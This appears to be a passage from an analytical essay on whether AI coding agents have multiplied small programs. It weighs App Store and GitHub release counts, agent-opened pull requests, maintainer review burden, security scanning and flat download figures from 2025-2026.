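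Whether to have an agent do a task directly or write a program for it depends largely on how often the task comes up. Suppose explaining the task to an agent and checking the result takes two minutes, while a program that took an hour to create does it in ten seconds. The program saves time overall after 33 uses, which is about a month for a daily task and 33 years for an annual one.

Litt gives another reason why people will keep using programs. He compares an AI assistant to a team of business analysts, who can answer almost any question but take time to reply, and an ordinary application to a dashboard, which does less but responds at once. When OpenAI's Greg Brockman showed ChatGPT trimming five seconds from a video, Litt objected that people can already do this on their phones by dragging a marker. This lets them see exactly where the cut will fall, instead of having to ask for slightly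 more or less. More capable models would not remove this advantage, because the delay comes partly from having to put the request into words.

Programs are also useful when several people need the same information at the same time. BoopSnoop stores a family's photos and delivers them to four phones, which an assistant answering one person's questions would not do by itself.

The objection is therefore strongest for rare tasks that one person does alone. Even for these, an agent often writes a short script, runs it once and discards it. Cheaper code has then produced another small program, but its user may never know it existed, and no public count would include it.

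## Counts of new programs, their users and their defects

If cheaper code makes more small programs worth writing, people should be releasing more of them. In spring 2026, new apps in Apple's App Store and new projects on GitHub were both appearing about twice as fast as a year earlier. App downloads have hardly grown, which suggests that few people use the new apps. But a program for a small audience would have few downloads even if it served that audience well, and many of the smallest programs are never posted publicly.

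### The flood that had not arrived by 2025

In September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge argued against AI coding tools in *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025). He had been an early enthusiast, but METR's first trial made him doubt his impressions, so he measured his own work. AI seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%, though he would have needed four more months of data to tell whether it made any difference. He then looked at charts of new software releases and found them "flat at best". Judge argued that if so many developers had become extraordinarily productive, there should have been a flood of shovelware, which is low-quality software released in bulk.

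His test had the advantage of not relying on how productive people felt. Its result was also consistent with App Store figures of the time. According to Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), developers released 448,000 new apps in 2024, only 6% more than in 2023 and less than half as many as in 2016.

But much of Judge's data ended around March or April 2025. Searls (2025) objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* that this was exactly when the tools became good enough to matter.

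Releases of new apps rose sharply soon afterwards. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that new iOS apps were flat for three years, then grew 24% for all of 2025 and 60% in December. Judge's claim that nobody was releasing more software than before is therefore out of date. His doubts about experienced programmers like himself could still be right, because the number of new apps also rises when people who have never programmed start making them.

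### New apps in the stores

Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a research firm that tracks what appears in the app stores. The number of new App Store apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% to nearly 600,000 in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800, 84% more than a year earlier.

Appfigures, a competitor, counted 557,000 apps in 2025 and an 80% increase in the first quarter of 2026. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) recommends taking such estimates "with a large grain of salt", but the two firms agree closely on the recent growth.

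At the pace of early 2026, developers would release about 940,000 apps in a year. That is close to the number in 2016, when they had no coding agents. The App Store was less crowded then, and many developers still hoped to make money there. The number of new apps therefore depends on expected rewards as well as the cost of programming.

Appfigures mentions two other reasons for the growth in 2025: small developers had learned to promote apps through TikTok, and subscriptions had made even minor apps profitable. Neither explains well why growth sped up so much at the end of the year. MacStories points out that the speedup coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a much better coding model. The timing makes AI the most likely main cause, although nobody has separated its effect from the others.

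The number of new apps on Google Play, the main store for Android phones, has changed less steadily. In December 2025, Appfigures called its trend "a very different story" from that of Apple's store. According to AI Directory (2026), Appfigures found that new apps across the two stores rose by 60% in the first quarter of 2026. New apps on Apple's store rose by 80%, so those on Google's must have risen by less than 60%. In April, the combined number was up 104% and Apple's only 89%, so Google's had more than doubled. Part of the swing may come from the store's rules or from incomplete data for April, since the amount of Android software people wrote probably did not change that abruptly.

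Spam also inflates these counts. A developer can publish the same quiz app twenty times with different questions, and each version adds one to the total. *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why* cites Apple's figures for 2024, when the company rejected more than 320,000 submissions that were spam, copied other apps or misled users. If one in ten of these had got through, the number of new apps that year would have been about 7% higher, though some were probably repeated attempts with the same app.

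The firms record when an app first appears, so an app that its developer abandons after a week counts as much toward the year's total as a successful one.

### New projects on GitHub

GitHub's counts include far more software than the app stores' counts do, but they are easier to misread. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. A commit is one saved set of changes, and a push uploads one or more commits to GitHub.

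In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that there were now 275 million a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). That weekly rate is about 14 times the 2025 average, but most of the increase probably comes from comparing two different counts. The figure of nearly 1 billion appears in GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025). @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは* explains that the report's activity figures cover only public repositories unless it states otherwise.

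The 2026 report counts commits in all repositories, public and private. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) reproduces its table, which gives a total of 12.9 billion commits for 2025, or an average of 248 million a week. The weekly figure of 275 million for April 2026 is only 11% above that average.

The large increase came over the following months. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. Even these numbers do not fit the annual total of 34.3 billion, because if commits never fell from one month to the next, the twelve months to September could have had at most about 29 billion. GitHub's figures are good evidence of a very large increase, but not of its exact size.

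Commits are a poor measure of how many programs people make. If a programmer saves her work ten times while building a tool, and an agent saves its work eighty times while building the same one, the agent makes eight times as many commits but still only one tool. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, among repositories created in 2026, those with a file of instructions for an agent had eight times as many commits as the average new repository. GitHub warns that this is only a correlation, and people may set up agents mainly for their more ambitious projects.

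GitHub excluded spam and identifiable bots from its 2026 report, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). This does not remove the commits an agent makes while working for a person.

New repositories are a closer measure of new programs. There were 121 million in the year to August 2025, or about 10 million a month. *Ninety Million Pull Requests* (basilsworkshop, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, gave a figure of 20 million a month.

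| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New App Store apps (Appfigures) | 448,000 | 557,000 | up 80% in the first quarter |
| New App Store apps (Sensor Tower) | about 460,000 | nearly 600,000 | 235,800 in the first quarter, up 84% |
| New GitHub repositories | – | 121 million | 20 million a month in spring |
| Merged pull requests on GitHub | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion |
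| Commits on GitHub | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion |

GitHub's years in the last two rows end in September.

A repository can also hold a homework exercise, a page of notes or a quickly abandoned experiment. In 2025, only about 63% of public repositories had a README, the file that explains a project's purpose. The owners of the rest probably did not expect anyone else to use their repositories.

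Since June 2026, about 55% of all commits have gone to new repositories, so agents are working on new projects as well as tidying up old code. But the number of repositories each developer worked on rose by only 10% over the year. It should have risen more if established programmers had started twice as many projects and kept them all going, so many of the extra repositories must belong to newcomers or have been abandoned soon after they were created.

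### Who makes the new programs

TechSpot (2026) attributes the surge in apps mainly to people with little or no coding experience, who describe what they want to services such as Replit and Bolt.new. Programmers made nearly all the apps in the boom of the 2010s. This explanation is plausible, but app stores do not record whether a developer can program.

The mix of new apps has changed in a way that fits the argument for small programs. Games are still the largest category, but utilities have moved up to second place and lifestyle apps to third. Productivity apps have also entered the top five, which they were not in during the first quarters of 2024 or 2025. Someone who wants a program such as a unit converter or a habit tracker for their own use can specify it in a paragraph.

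GitHub's data suggest that programming is also spreading to other industries. For its 2026 report, the company sorted a sample of public repositories created since 2022 by industry. Those related to mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction increased about 65-fold, and those related to construction 17- or 18-fold. Those related to manufacturing grew the least, about threefold. The largest increases may mostly reflect how few such repositories existed in 2022.

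It is less clear that agents wrote these programs. Agents opened about 9% of the pull requests in construction repositories, the highest share of any industry. In mining, health care and agriculture, the share was below 3%, even though more than 40% of the repositories mentioned AI. Many of those repositories may contain programs that use AI rather than ones that AI wrote. People working alone often save changes without opening a pull request, so this measure could miss the smallest projects.

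Some of the new programs connect or alter existing software. The number of new public repositories that mention interoperability or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) rose from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 130,000 in 2026. Many people therefore seem to be trying to get around the closed applications that worried Litt and his co-authors, but the counts do not measure how often they succeed.

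Inside companies, small programs often replace favours between colleagues. One Anthropic employee said office life used to depend on requests such as help getting a script to work, which people now take to Claude. Such a script may have one user and be used for ten minutes.

### The work of reviewing and maintaining

About 2,600 new apps a day appeared in Apple's App Store in early 2026, up from 1,400 a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower. Reviewers had to approve each of these apps and also handle the ones they rejected. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, has warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and let malicious apps through, according to TechSpot.

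Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have fewer options than Apple, which can hire more reviewers or use AI to help them. A stranger can ask an agent to improve a project in two minutes, and the maintainer may then need half an hour to discover that the change does not work. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026) reports that GitHub compares the resulting mass of low-quality contributions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a website so many requests that it can no longer serve its real visitors. Maintainers often find it quicker to write a change themselves than to repair the one they received.

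The number of contributions is rising fast. Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. That was more than 40% of all pull requests on the site, up from 17% in March. These figures imply that pull requests with no detectable agent rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. GitHub cannot detect every agent, so some of those also came from agents.

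AI World (2026) found a similar pattern in critical open-source projects, where contributions written by people rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, then fell for two months from March. Agents' pull requests are also somewhat harder to review, since 87% change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

In September, people merged 90% of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. In February, the agents' rate was 83%, slightly below the rate for the rest. Better models probably explain part of this improvement, but the average covers all of GitHub, including projects where people approve changes that their own agents wrote. A maintainer who receives dozens of unwanted changes from strangers can have a very different experience.

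Some maintainers now use AI to sort incoming reports, find duplicates and add labels. In 2025, only 5.5% of public repositories had the contributor guidelines that Saffron recommends.

### Security checks and defects

The growth in small programs could bring a lot of insecure software, particularly from people who cannot read the code. A typical beginner's mistake is to leave a secret key, which works like a password for an online service, in a program's files. If the files are public, anyone who finds the key can use the service at the owner's expense.

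GitHub can scan pushes for such keys and block any that contain them. It ran 5.8 billion of these scans in the year to September 2026, about four times as many as the year before, while commits rose by a factor of 2.7. A larger share of code now gets checked, but the number of scans does not show how many keys they found or missed.

GitHub's Dependabot looks for outdated components in a project and proposes newer versions. Projects merged more than 30 million of its changes during the year, and updates that remove known security flaws came at about twice the 2025 rate, an increase that roughly matches the growth in new repositories. However, Dependabot only helps if someone accepts its proposals, and owners of abandoned projects usually do not.

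Neither tool can determine whether a program does what its user needs, and programs outside GitHub and the app stores do not get these checks by default. A reviewer or scanner may catch a leaked key in a published app, but if employees release tools without telling the IT department, their company may not know which programs to examine.

The extra software, including projects abandoned after a day, also costs money to store and test, because each push can start automated jobs. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GitHub ran 3.26 billion automated workflows in September, more than four times as many as a year earlier. GitHub added 4 million processor cores in 2026 to keep up.

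### Programs outside every public count

Public counts include only published programs, and most people who write small programs have no reason to publish them. Sloan's photo app for his family has four users. If he had put it in the App Store, it would have added one new app and about four downloads to the totals. Saffron's repair to his screen-sharing window changed an existing program, so no count of new programs would have included it.

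Even on GitHub, private repositories received 81.5% of all contributions in the year to August 2025, though they made up 37% of repositories. Much of this work is ordinary company software. GitHub counts private repositories in its overall totals, but outsiders cannot see whether one holds a bank's payment system or a spreadsheet replacement for a team of five.

Other programs never reach GitHub. People keep scripts on their own computers or leave small web pages in the chat where an AI system wrote them.

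The app stores cover only a very small part of new software. People create about 20 million repositories a month on GitHub, or about 250 for every new app in Apple's store. Many contain nothing useful, but the rest could easily include the next version of a training framework or a tool that is useful to one household.

It is hard to prove that small programs have multiplied because code became easier to produce. People may have written just as many private scripts before but kept them on their own machines, whereas agents often set up a repository as part of their routine. The public counts would then rise even if the number of programs did not. That could explain some of the growth on GitHub, but not the growth in the App Store, where publishing still takes deliberate effort.

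### How many of the new apps have users

App Store downloads rose by only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first part of 2026, according to TechSpot, while the number of new apps grew much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang had also found that downloads did not keep up with releases.

Suppose new apps used to account for 10 of every 100 downloads. If 84% more of them appeared and each was as popular as new apps used to be, total downloads would rise to 108.4. If the total rises only to 102 and older apps still get 90 downloads, the new ones get 12. The average new app then has 35% fewer downloads than before. Alternatively, new apps may be as popular as before but have taken users from older ones.

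Computer games show the same weakness more directly. Steam, the largest store for PC games, receives over 20,000 new games a year, according to Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve’s Steam*. Valve, which owns Steam, labels games "limited" and restricts some of their features until they attract enough players. *Is building games faster really better?*, a post on a forum for game developers, found that the growth in releases in 2024 and 2025 seemed to consist of limited games, and that the number of games with a substantial audience had apparently not increased.

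But download figures are a poor measure of niche software. By Sensor Tower's count, developers released about 108,000 more apps in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If each had 250 users, they would add 27 million downloads, barely noticeable in a store with billions. A game that 200 people love would also remain "limited" on Steam. Flat downloads are good evidence against a wave of new hits, but they don't show whether an app has 250 satisfied users or was abandoned after one use.

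Telling these apart requires knowing how many people still use each new app a few months after its release. Apple and the developers each have some of this information, but total downloads do not include it.

Most of the additional apps in the stores probably have few users. People who put an app through Apple's review usually hope that strangers will find it, and would be disappointed with a few dozen users. People who want a program only for themselves, their family or their team can often avoid the stores. Small programs are most likely to be worth the effort when their users asked for them, but those programs are also the least likely to appear in any count, so the public figures could include most of the failures and miss most of the successes.
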